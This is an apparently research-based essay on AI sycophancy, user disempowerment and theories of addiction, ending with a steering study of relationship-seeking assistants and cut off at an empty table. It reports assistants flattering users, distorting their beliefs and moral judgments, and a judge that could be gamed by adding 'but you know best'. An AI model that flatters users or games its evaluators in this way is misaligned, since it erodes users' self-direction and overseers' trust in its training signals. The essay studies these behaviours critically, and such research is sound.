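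Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across subjects, so differences in how people rate conversations about, say, relationships and coding don't fully explain it.

Where distortion had actually happened, ratings were well below average if users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values or had made value judgments that were not their own, but above average if they had adopted false beliefs. This is partly because of how the researchers identified these cases. They often identified a distorted action by the user's regret, as when one user wrote that she should have listened to her own intuition. Someone who writes that is already unhappy with the conversation and likely to rate it low. The researchers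 identified a distorted belief by the user's acceptance of it, as when a user thanked the assistant for opening his eyes. Most of these users went on believing what they had been told, so they could not mark the answer down for misleading them.

A user may therefore approve less of an assistant when she notices that it has harmed her, but still approve of it when the harm also changes how she sees things. This is also why Dana's gladness is weak evidence.

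The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence. Users chose which conversations to rate, and they rated each one as a whole. The researchers could not compare a flagged answer with a less distorting answer to the same person at the same moment, so they could not say which answer that person would have preferred. The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rose during the year, sharply around June 2025, but the researchers could not attribute the rise to any one cause. Models had changed, and the people who gave ratings and what they were willing to confide may have changed too.

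### What a preference model rewards

High ratings affect an assistant only if its training reflects them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might invite a disempowering answer, such as ones where a user asks to be told what to do, and kept the 360 that drew such answers most often. They then generated 32 answers to each and had another Claude model judge which were disempowering.

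The test is called best-of-N sampling. The researchers take N answers and keep only the one that the preference model scores highest, so the model's scoring has more effect on the result as N grows. Disempowering answers would become more common with larger N if the model tended to score them above other answers, and rarer if it tended to score them below. Their rate hardly changed as N increased.

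This preference model did not strongly favor disempowering answers, which is reassuring because users' raw ratings suggested that it might. The difference could be due to the other qualities it had learned to reward, much as OpenAI's main reward signal had limited flattery before the April update. But the preference model also did little to discourage disempowering answers. If an assistant already tends to settle people's moral questions for them, training it with this preference model may not change that.

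The test was artificial because the researchers chose prompts that tended to produce bad answers. Picking the best of 32 answers also probably applies much weaker pressure than full reinforcement learning. The judge was unreliable too, sometimes classifying two answers with the same advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained on such a judge's classifications might learn to add the phrase without changing anything else.

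### Beliefs and behaviour after flattering advice

Experiments with people can supply the comparison that ratings lack, because researchers can randomly assign participants to receive different answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 widely used models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where other members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

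The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had found at fault in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with an assistant set up either to affirm what they had done or to disapprove of it.

The clearest effect was on beliefs. In the imagined disputes, people who read the flattering reply rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right than people who read the critical one. In conversations about real conflicts, the difference was 25%, or about one point on a seven-point scale. The change is easier to call a distortion in the imagined disputes, because many outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts this way, and some of those participants may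 well have been right.

The evidence about behaviour is more indirect. Participants who had received flattering answers were less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. These figures measure intentions, and Cheng and colleagues did not track what people went on to do. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute. In it, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

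Participants also rated the flattering answers as higher in quality, by 9% to 15%, and trusted the assistant more. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. Telling people whether a reply came from a person or an AI changed how much they trusted it, but didn't significantly change how much it influenced their judgment. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result from a comparison of three kinds of warning with no warning. If these findings hold up, informing users about flattery is a poor way to protect their self-direction, although they may still be owed that information.

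One weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is the lack of a neutral assistant. The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The researchers had tried neutral answers, but people often took them as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral assistant, and their results are milder. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, except for a control group that used none. Those who used the flattering assistant were no more certain of their views and no less intellectually humble than those who used the neutral one. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale),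 but they spent as much time with other people. These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who asked about one dispute straight after one conversation, but they suggest that changing people's minds about a quarrel doesn't necessarily change how they think in general.

### The thin evidence about desires

None of these results about beliefs shows that a person's wants have changed. Someone who becomes convinced that she was right in a quarrel may still want to apologise when she is wrong. Sharma and colleagues' three distortions aren't direct measures of desire either, and Williams and colleagues' simulated users had no desires to change.

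Cheng and colleagues found that people were 13% more likely to say they would go back to the flattering assistant with similar questions. But they said this after only one exchange, and wanting to repeat a pleasant experience is a much smaller change than giving up the wish to be challenged.

Each week, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned assistant and from close friends and family. People generally still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for users of the flattering assistant than for users of the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, even though the assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations. The researchers link it mainly to users feeling understood. Assistants with memory might have a larger effect, but this is a guess.

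This result may mean that using the flattering assistant changed what people wanted from a confidant. Or perhaps people had wanted to feel understood all along, and the assistant changed only which source of advice they preferred, because it reliably gave them that feeling. The difference appeared early, which fits the second reading slightly better, because repeated exposure would more likely have changed the desire gradually.

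In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with all three kinds of assistant, without labels, and choose which to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Many people therefore prefer flattery after only a few minutes, before an assistant has had much time to change them.

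Users' accounts suggest that people also differ in how they regard this preference. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users wrote special instructions to stop the flattery. Others, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, deliberately sought affirmation and said it helped them. Some compared their need for it to an addiction, a theme that made up about 1.4% of the discussion by a rough keyword count. The posts were found by searching for discussion of flattery, so they came mostly from people who had noticed it. Dana would probably not have posted, because she doesn't think her assistant is flattering her.

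Her case depends on whether months of gentle answers can weaken a person's wish to be challenged. Little evidence bears on this directly, apart from a four-week trial of relationship-seeking assistants that looked at wanting an assistant separately from liking it. Ibrahim and colleagues had most of what they needed to test it, including a challenging assistant and three weeks of use, but the 500 people who chose between the assistants were not the people who had used them for three weeks. Offering the three-week users the same choice before and after that period would show whether people who regularly use a flattering assistant come to want more flattery.

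## Is addiction a disease or a way of choosing?

Philosophers treat addiction as a standard example of an influence that undermines self-government, and some of the ChatGPT users in Noshin and colleagues' study compared their need for affirmation to an addiction. Both groups assume that addicts have lost some control over what they do. Researchers disagree about how much control addicts lose, and how they lose it. On one view, repeated drug use changes the brain in ways that make further use compulsive. On the other, addicts choose drugs in much the same way as people choose anything else, and the problem lies in the results of those choices. Nearly all the evidence concerns alcohol, nicotine and illegal drugs.

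### What repeated use does to the brain

In 1997 Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, declared addiction a brain disease. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* (Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues, 2021) defends an updated version of this view and explains that the original was mainly a response to people who saw addiction as a weakness of character rather than a medical problem. An influential comparison from 2000 supported the disease view by showing that addiction resembled diabetes, high blood pressure and asthma in how often patients relapsed and how well they kept to treatment.

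Nora Volkow, a later director of the institute, describes the biology in detail with Koob and McLellan in *Neurobiologic Advances from the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* (2016). They divide addiction into three recurring stages: bingeing, withdrawal and craving.

Bingeing depends on learning. All known addictive drugs cause sharp rises in dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain's reward regions. When a reward comes repeatedly, dopamine cells start responding to whatever comes before it instead of to the reward itself. A place, a friend or a mood that has often preceded drug use can then trigger craving, even long after the person has stopped using. Food and sex eventually satisfy the desire for more, but drugs act on the dopamine system directly and go on raising dopamine however much someone has taken.

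During withdrawal, pleasure fades and distress grows. Addicts get a much smaller dopamine response from their drug than people without an addiction do, the opposite of what researchers once expected. They also respond less to everyday rewards such as relationships. Their stress circuits become overactive, so they feel bad when the drug wears off and take more for relief, which makes the next withdrawal worse. Many cannot understand why they keep taking the drug when it no longer seems pleasant. This puzzle has led some researchers to distinguish wanting a drug from liking it.

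In the craving stage, the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and self-control, works less well. According to Volkow and colleagues, this is why addicts can sincerely decide to stop and then fail.

Relapse is central to this account because it often happens after the obvious causes have gone. Someone who has been sober for six months has no drug in her body and is past the worst of withdrawal. If she starts again after running into an old friend, the addiction has probably left a lasting change in her, plausibly a learned response to cues combined with weakened self-control. Defenders of the account therefore recommend long-term treatment and not just detoxification. But Heilig and colleagues no longer treat a relapsing course as part of what makes addiction a brain disease. They think it describes only some patients, mostly severe ones.

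The link between these brain changes and behaviour is weaker than the description may suggest. Heilig and colleagues accept that brain scans cannot diagnose addiction, that many of the differences they show also appear in other psychiatric disorders, and that most studies compare people at a single time, which makes it hard to tell causes from effects. They rely heavily on animal experiments for evidence about causes. Drug use alone is also clearly not enough to cause severe addiction, since Volkow and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of people exposed to addictive drugs develop the most severe form.

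### What "compulsive" means

Defenders of the disease account often call drug use in addiction compulsive, but they haven't always explained what they mean. Perring (2011), in *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*, examines an earlier article by Volkow and Joanna Fowler. They pointed out that part of the frontal cortex is unusually active both in addicts and in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and suggested that this could explain compulsive drug use. Perring objects that they never define the word. They come closest when they contrast compulsion with seeking pleasure. But people often do things they won't enjoy and expect to regret, and many philosophers think such actions can be free.

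Heilig and colleagues more carefully distinguish two meanings of "compulsive". In obsessive-compulsive disorder, a person may wash her hands until the skin breaks although she consciously wants to stop, because resisting brings eventually unbearable anxiety. In addiction research, the word usually means inflexible use that continues despite its consequences, as when someone keeps drinking knowing that he has cirrhosis. This meaning doesn't require that he want to stop. Volkow and colleagues, however, define addiction as involving compulsive use "despite the desire to stop". The two definitions therefore differ over an addict who is content with his habit, an important figure in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on the will.

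Heilig and colleagues deny that any serious theory of addiction means that addicts literally cannot do otherwise. They say that most addicts can choose well much or perhaps most of the time, but are measurably more likely to choose badly, sometimes with fatal results. They call addiction a "disorder of choice preferences", in which addicts overvalue immediate rewards, prefer the drug despite the harm it does, and keep changing their minds.

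This is a big concession to the critics, but a higher probability of giving in doesn't show how hard it would have been to refuse, which is an important question. Someone might drink on nine evenings out of ten because the desire was nearly irresistible each time, or because he hardly tried to resist it.

### When is a brain dysfunction a disease?

In *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2013) accepts nearly everything that neuroscientists have found about addiction but denies that it is a brain disease. He finds it plausible that the dopamine system goes wrong in addiction. According to a leading theory, dopamine signals that a reward was better than expected, and the signal fades once someone has learned what to expect. Drugs raise dopamine chemically, so the signal comes every time, and the brain keeps raising its estimate of the drug even though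 the drug has not improved.

Levy argues that this is not enough. For him, a condition is a brain disease only if it meets two requirements:

- its basis in the brain is pathological;
- that pathology is sufficient to impair the person in almost any environment she could realistically live in.

Levy argues that a condition is a brain disease only if it involves a brain dysfunction and that dysfunction impairs people in almost any setting. Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia meet both requirements. Dyslexia shows why the second is needed, because it would be odd to say that people suffered from it before writing existed. Levy thinks addiction also fails the second requirement, because cravings depend on cues that some people can avoid. A drinker who has been sober for years may still have the altered brain but live perfectly well. Most people addicted to caffeine suffer no impairment, and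 even some heroin addicts with a safe and reliable supply may not. Levy concludes that addiction is often a disease, and may always involve brain dysfunction, but is a disorder of a person in a particular social setting.

His argument depends heavily on which environments count as accessible. He includes economic, social and moral burdens, so a quiet town without dealers may not be accessible to someone who can't afford to leave her neighbourhood. His test also implies that a peanut allergy would not be a disease if society could cheaply remove the danger. He accepts this, but many readers will doubt the test because of it. He also treats damage to self-control, which might impair someone nearly anywhere, as probably minor, but if it is severe in some addicts, his argument fails for them.

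Heilig and colleagues avoid the objection by using a looser definition. They follow a 1960 view that a disease is a label doctors agree on for a group of harmful changes in the body's structure or function, together with the decline in a person's life that accompanies them. They think the label is justified because diagnosis leads to treatment, which works very well for opioid addiction. That is a good reason for doctors to use the word, but we learn much less from it about whether an addict can control what she does.

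*Reevaluating the brain disease model of addiction* (Blithikioti, Fried and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have switched between two senses of "brain disease". In the narrow sense, a condition must resemble a clear case such as Alzheimer's disease, in which a brain fault precedes the mental symptoms and exists independently of them. In the broad sense, every mental disorder is a brain disease because all mental activity involves the brain.

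They reject both senses of "brain disease". A person can have brain cancer without symptoms, but nobody can have an addiction without its symptoms, because doctors diagnose it from them. Researchers call a difference in the brain a dysfunction largely because it goes with behaviour they already consider disordered. What counts as disordered also depends on context. Someone who leaves a work meeting for a shot of vodka seems to have a problem, while someone who leaves for a cigarette does not. The broad sense includes far too much, since it would make divorce a brain disease if divorce causes depression through changes in the brain, as it presumably does.

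Blithikioti and colleagues think that Heilig and colleagues have defended the disease account by making it narrower and vaguer. It now covers only severe addiction, whose boundary is unclear, and when its defenders say only that neurobiology is an undeniable part of addiction, nobody can disagree. This seems a fair criticism of the label, but less so of the research. Blithikioti and colleagues themselves mention a 2022 study in which some smokers lost their addiction after a stroke, and the damage mapped onto a common brain network. If other researchers show that this network is reliable and specific to addiction, it would be stronger evidence than most scans. Blithikioti and colleagues also agree that severe, relapsing cases exist, with brain changes related to a reduced ability to choose freely.

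### Addiction as a plan

Choice accounts of addiction start from how people weigh rewards against drawbacks. In the boldest of these accounts, *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, the economists Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational in the sense that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan to maximize their satisfaction over time.

In their model, a person's satisfaction at any moment is u(y, c, S). Here c is how much of the addictive good she consumes, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is her "consumption capital", the accumulated effect of past use. In its simplest form, the stock changes according to

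dS/dt = c − δS,

so using the drug adds to it, while the effects of past use wear off at the rate δ. She chooses her consumption over her whole life, within her budget, and discounts later satisfaction at the rate σ. A larger σ means that she cares less about the future.

Past use of a harmful drug lowers the satisfaction a person gets from any given amount, which is called tolerance. It also raises the drug's marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from taking a little more. A heavy drinker may therefore miss a drink more than he used to, even though he enjoys his evenings less.

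Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for a person if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. A higher marginal utility is necessary for this but not sufficient, because a growing stock also makes further use more costly. Near a steady level of use, the condition is

(σ + 2δ)α_cs > −α_ss.

The term α_cs measures how strongly past use increases the value of present use, and −α_ss measures how quickly the harm from the stock worsens as the stock grows. A person is therefore more likely to become addicted if α_cs is large, if she cares little about the future, or if the effects of past use wear off quickly. The last condition makes addiction more likely because each dose then does less lasting harm.

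If the pull is strong enough, there is a tipping point. Someone whose stock is slightly above it uses more and more, while someone slightly below it uses less and less until she stops. A temporary event such as a divorce or a war can push a person above it, and she may stay addicted after the event ends. The tipping point also explains why people end strong addictions abruptly. Future heavy use makes present use more worthwhile, so near the tipping point a small change can switch the best plan from heavy use to none.

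The model also predicts that addicts who plan ahead, unlike those who consider only today, should cut down when the government announces a future price rise, because they expect to use less later. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* reports that earlier tests of this prediction were fragile, but finds strong evidence that cigarette consumption falls after states announce tax increases and before the increases take effect. Becker and Murphy also point to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking. Eleven years later, cigarette consumption per person was an estimated 34% lower.

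This is good evidence that many smokers think about the future, but weaker evidence that they follow a consistent lifelong plan, since someone who keeps breaking her resolutions may still respond to an announced tax.

Critics also objected that rational addicts ought to be happy, but real ones are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people may become addicted because they are already unhappy, and would be even unhappier without the drug. They compare smokers who say they want to stop but cannot with single people who say they want to marry but cannot. In their view, both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently greater than the short-term losses.

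That may be right about someone who is trying one method of quitting after another. It fits less well when a smoker asks a friend to hide her cigarettes and not to return them however much she begs. A consistent planner wouldn't need to do this, because she could trust herself to follow her plan.

### Better each day, worse overall

In *Addiction and Choice*, the psychologist Gene Heyman (2013) agrees that drug use in addiction is voluntary but denies that it is rational. He relies on melioration, the tendency to choose whichever option is more rewarding at the moment, ignoring how each choice affects the value of later ones. In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) apply the idea to decisions that people spread over time, such as how often to exercise or how much to save, and argue that the results can be predictably bad by the person's own standards.

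An invented example shows how this could produce an addiction. Suppose Sam used a drug on x of the last ten days. A day with the drug is worth 10 − 0.6x to him, and a sober day is worth 8 − 0.8x.

| Drug days in every ten | Value of a drug day | Value of a sober day | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 7.42 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Whatever Sam did over the last ten days, using the drug today is better than staying sober. The difference is 2 + 0.2x, which is always positive and grows as he uses more. But each time he uses, he makes both options worse for the next ten days, so he gets 4 a day if he uses every day and 8 a day if he never uses.

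Stopping is hard even though nothing forces him to keep using. After ten days of use, his first sober day is worth 0, while another day on the drug would have been worth 4. Each further sober day is worth 0.8 more than the one before. For the first five days he is worse off than if he had continued, and his total takes eleven days to catch up, so quitting would look like a mistake to anyone who considered only the first week.

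One of Becker and Murphy's planners, given the same values and no previous drug use, would start only if each day counted for about 21% less to him than the day before. Sam can start without being that impatient because he compares only one day's options with each other, never one way of living with another. Heyman calls the result of comparing a day's options a local optimum and the result of comparing ways of living a global optimum. He thinks people give up drugs when something such as concern for their children or their reputation makes them compare ways of living.

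Heyman supports this with experiments. In one, he and Richard Herrnstein arranged the rewards so that melioration would produce the lowest possible total, but their subjects still moved towards melioration. In another, current and former heavy drug users were more likely than other people to meliorate when the task allowed both strategies. That result doesn't show whether this way of choosing led to the drug use or resulted from it.

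The theory has more difficulty explaining people who already take the wider view. Many addicts know, even while using, that they would be better off sober. *How do people choose between local and global bookkeeping?* (1996), a commentary on Heyman's earlier work, argues that melioration cannot explain why someone who has learned the wider view doesn't easily act on it. It proposes that a person also has to bargain with herself across time. Berridge and Robinson (2010), in *Control versus causation of addiction*, similarly question whether features such as a drug's immediate rewards can explain relapse. In Sam's case, the drug's advantage is smallest when he has been sober for ten days or more, and the numbers don't explain why a strong craving should return months later when he walks past a particular bar.

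### Why resolutions fail

Hyperbolic discounting explains part of this. Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. If each day's delay reduced its value by the same percentage, they would never change their minds just because time had passed. On the hyperbolic account, value instead falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. A common formula is

V = A/(1 + kD),

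where A is the value of the reward if it came at once, D is the delay, and k measures impatience.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that getting high at a party is worth 50 to Sam and passing a drug test for a job ten days later is worth 100. He cannot have both. Let k be 0.2 per day.

| When Sam considers it | Party | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days before the party | 50/5 = 10 | 100/7 ≈ 14.3 |
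| 5 days before | 50/2 = 25 | 100/4 = 25 |
| At the party | 50 | 100/3 ≈ 33.3 |

Twenty days before the party, Sam prefers the job and may sincerely promise everyone that he will stay sober. Five days before it, he values the job and the drug equally, and after that he prefers the drug, although he has learned nothing new about either. By the following week he may well wish he had kept his promise.

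Researchers have found this kind of reversal in animals and in people. According to the psychiatrist George Ainslie, people did not show it in an experiment that paid small amounts of money within a single session, but they regularly do when the reward is relief from a loud noise, or when they have to wait weeks, months or years for money. The pattern is therefore not peculiar to addicts. Drugs are well suited to produce it because their benefits come quickly and most of their harms come later.

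Hyperbolic discounting also explains why a smoker has her friend hide the cigarettes. In the morning, while the next cigarette is still some way off, she prefers not to smoke, but she knows she will have changed her mind by evening. Heilig and colleagues describe the same instability in people who promise that this cigarette will be their last, but they attribute it to a disordered brain.

### How many people stop

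The strongest evidence for choice accounts comes from surveys of the general population. Heyman uses a US survey of more than 42,000 people, in which interviewers asked those who had ever met the criteria for dependence how long it had lasted. For each drug, roughly the same proportion of those still dependent recovered each year, however long they had been dependent. Half of those dependent on cocaine had recovered within 4 years, compared with 6 years for cannabis and 16 for alcohol.

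| Drug | Years until half had recovered | Still dependent after 10 years, at a constant rate | Long-lasting cases in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 | 18% | About 5%, well into their 40s |
| Cannabis | 6 | 31% | About 8%, well into their 50s |
| Alcohol | 16 | 65% | More than 15%, well into their 60s |

Dependence on an illegal drug typically begins at about 20, and most people who become dependent on one have recovered by about 30. The same is not true of alcohol. Recovery means not meeting the criteria for dependence for at least a year, so some people who had recovered may still have been using drugs at a lower level.

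Goldberg (2019) describes similar results from other surveys in *The (in)Significance of the Addiction Debate*. In one, half of those who had ever been addicted had no symptoms by age 25, and about three-quarters had none by 37. Outcomes are much worse in studies of patients, with relapse rates of 60% or even 90% after treatment. But most addicts never enter treatment, and those who do often have other physical or mental illnesses, so doctors see an unusual group. According to Heyman, nearly all research on addicts until the mid-1970s was based on such groups, and some samples consisted almost entirely of men with long arrest records and poor work histories.

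Heyman says that most people recover without professional help. In his survey, only 16% of those currently dependent were in treatment, including self-help groups. That figure covers one period, so it understates how many people ever get help, but he also cites research on people who quit on their own. They tend to be married, with more schooling, higher incomes and no other psychiatric illness. They say they stopped because of money, the law, or a wish to be better parents. Heyman argues that people make all major decisions for reasons like these, but that wanting to make their parents proud doesn't help anyone recover from Alzheimer's disease.

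Alzheimer's disease is a more convenient comparison for him than diabetes, because diabetics can improve their condition by eating differently, and may do so for the sake of their children. When a person's reasons affect her recovery, that is evidence against literal compulsion, but it doesn't show that she was never ill.

Heyman also argues that because the yearly rate of recovery stays constant, long drug use does not make people less likely to quit. The survey isn't enough to show this, because years of dependence are only a rough measure of how much of a drug someone has taken, and a constant rate for a whole population doesn't mean that each person's chances stay the same.

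### Heilig and colleagues' reply

Heilig and colleagues accept that many people recover without treatment, but doubt that all of them were ever addicted. They cite a study in which researchers interviewed people twice, five years apart, to see whether those who first qualified for a lifetime history of alcohol dependence still did. A lifetime history is permanent, so everyone who qualified the first time should have qualified again. Among people from treatment units, about 90% of the women and 95% of the men did. In a general population sample, only about 30% of the women and 65% of the men did.

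Many people who appear in surveys to have recovered may therefore have been misdiagnosed, mostly in mild cases. Current US criteria make this problem worse, because they require only two of eleven symptoms for a diagnosis of substance use disorder. Heilig and colleagues would reserve the word "addiction" for people towards the severe end.

They add that nearly 10% of the survey's alcohol-dependent participants never recovered during the study. Since about 12.5% of Americans become dependent on alcohol at some time, this group makes up more than 1% of the population. Heyman's analysis also leaves out opioids, for which the outlook is much worse. After 10 to 30 years, fewer than 30% of surviving opioid addicts have achieved stable abstinence, and opioid addicts die at about 15 times the rate of the general population.

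This reply weakens the claim that addiction in general is a passing phase, but if only severe cases count as addiction, it is hardly surprising that addiction lasts. It is also unclear what makes those cases severe. A man with chronic depression, no job and no family may find it hard to stop because of what the drug has done to his brain, because he has little reason to stop, or both. Heyman's surveys and the figures from treatment units are compatible with either explanation.

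### Veterans and rewards

The best-known evidence that circumstances matter in addiction comes from American soldiers who served in the Vietnam War. Lee Robins studied soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam, and Perring reports that only 5% of them were still addicted in the first year after they came home. That rate is remarkably low for an opioid, given the long-term figures that Heilig and colleagues cite.

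Choice theorists take this as evidence that addicts can stop when their lives change. But the soldiers also left behind the places, people and stresses they associated with heroin, and on Volkow and colleagues' account those cues help cause craving. The result supports Levy's view more than either side's, since a change of environment apparently removed most of the impairment. However, Becker and Murphy, citing later work by Robins, say that many veterans did not end their addiction and that others became dependent on alcohol.

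Experiments with rewards are easier to interpret because the researchers control what changes. Perring describes work by Stephen Higgins's group in which cocaine addicts were paid to stay off the drug and taught about its effects. They abstained significantly longer than people in a twelve-step programme. Doctors now call this kind of treatment contingency management. Animals behave similarly. After extensive training to take cocaine, rats readily gave it up for a sweet drink, and other experiments found the same with heroin, methamphetamine and alcohol.

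If "compulsive" meant that an addict could not do otherwise, these results would refute the claim that addiction is compulsive. Heilig and colleagues agree, but say they never meant that. They think addicts choose badly more often than they would without the addiction, which is consistent with rewards working.

A payment can succeed when the threat of losing a job or a marriage has failed, which is strange because the payment is surely worth less. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* suggests that the payment works because it is concrete, arrives soon, and makes people deliberate about a definite alternative. Hyperbolic discounting would also explain it, because a modest reward this week can outweigh a much larger one next year. The result fits Becker and Murphy's model less well, since a consistent planner would already have taken the job and the marriage into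 account.

In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, Hogarth (2020) gives distress a larger role. After reviewing laboratory work on people and animals, Hogarth concludes that drug users mostly take drugs for what they expect to get from them, and value the drugs more when stressed, unhappy or in withdrawal. The evidence that drug use becomes an automatic habit is weaker. In an early experiment that fits this view, chimpanzees normally chose a banana over morphine, but chose morphine when they were dependent and in withdrawal. They were still choosing, but morphine was now worth more to them because they felt ill without it.

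### What each account explains best

Goldberg argues that the two sides mostly accept the same findings, and that calling addiction a disease or a choice settles very little. She thinks the real disagreement is about addicts' capacities, especially how much control they have lost. Heyman's view on that is closer to the view of Heilig and colleagues than their titles suggest. Heyman admits that some addicts' condition fits the description of a chronic disease, and Heilig and colleagues admit that most addicts can still choose well much of the time.

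The brain disease account best explains why craving can return after long abstinence and why the same drug affects people so differently. It is also the most convincing account of severe opioid addiction, although much of what it explains would be true whether or not we called addiction a disease. Choice accounts better explain when people stop, why many stop without treatment, and why money and announced taxes affect them.

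The choice accounts are good at explaining different things. Becker and Murphy explain why people respond to expected prices and why they end strong addictions abruptly. Melioration explains how someone can slide into a way of life he would never have chosen as a whole, even though he never acted against his preference at the time. Hyperbolic discounting best explains why someone breaks a sincere promise when temptation comes, without assuming brain damage.

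Some cases fit more than one account. If a woman who has been sober for a year uses heroin at a friend's flat, the flat may have triggered a learned craving, or she may have chosen the drug because it was suddenly within reach. In either case, an immediate payment might have persuaded her to refuse, but that would show only that she could refuse when paid that amount, not how hard it would have been to refuse without payment. Several intermediate accounts of addiction are attempts to describe that difficulty without treating her drug use as either a free choice or the result of an irresistible desire.

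## Wanting an assistant more while liking it less

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) distinguish wanting something, the pull to seek it again, from liking it, the pleasure of having it. They argue that in addiction, repeated drug use strengthens the wanting but not the liking. If something similar can happen with an assistant, people may return to it more and more often without enjoying it more.

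### How wanting separates from liking

When Robinson and Berridge proposed the theory in 1993, most researchers thought that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal. This didn't explain why people start using nicotine, which gives little pleasure, why they keep using cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal, or why they often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Researchers also generally believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward.

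Experiments on rats suggested otherwise. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do, so their faces show whether they like what is in their mouths. Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain regions most involved in reward. The rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any other reward on their own, but they still licked their lips when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made other rats pursue food more, but not enjoy it more.

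According to the theory, repeated drug use can make this system overreact to anything a person associates with the drug. This happens only in vulnerable people, but it can last for years, so a strong urge may return even when someone does not expect to enjoy the drug much. Robinson and Berridge call this a "motivational compulsion" and compare it to starvation, where a person can refuse food once or several times, but few people could refuse it every time.

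The evidence in people is less direct but consistent with this. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Some medicines for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, in some cases to gamble or shop compulsively. Other patients crave far more of their medication than their doctors prescribe, but don't like it more than patients without this craving do.

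Robinson and Berridge's theory requires only that wanting grows out of proportion to liking, so liking doesn't have to fall. They say critics have often misunderstood this, partly because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline.

We normally treat demand for something as evidence that it satisfies people. Becker and Murphy's heavy drinker misses a drink more and enjoys his evenings less than he used to, but his demand is still evidence of a benefit, because each drink makes his evening better than it would have been without it. Robinson and Berridge, however, allow for people wanting something that doesn't benefit them. In the most extreme demonstration, researchers stimulated part of rats' brains whenever the rats met a rod that gave them painful shocks. The rats kept returning to touch the rod, and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

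A thumbs-up mostly records how much a user liked an assistant's answer, while how often she returns also depends on how much she wants to use it. OpenAI took both measures as signs that people liked its flattering update of GPT-4o. If wanting and liking can separate, a company that trains or selects assistants for return visits could make users want an assistant more without liking it more, and the increase in visits would look like success.

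### Four weeks with a friendlier assistant

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for a separation between wanting and liking in people who talked to an assistant regularly. They made five versions of one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, that differed in how relationship-seeking their behavior was toward the user.

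As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Using pairs of friendly and distant answers, Kirk and colleagues found a direction v in these numbers that makes friendly answers more likely. At one layer of the model, they replaced the activations h with

h + λv,

where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The friendliest version (λ = 1) joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and took an interest in the user. The most distant one (λ = −1) was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 the model behaved as usual. Written instructions could have produced similar characters, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, and the steered model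 by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to one version of the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About nine in ten finished. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned each person a version, either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and an assistant with or without memory of earlier conversations.

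The table compares the two friendly versions with the two distant ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Friendly minus distant, in points | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
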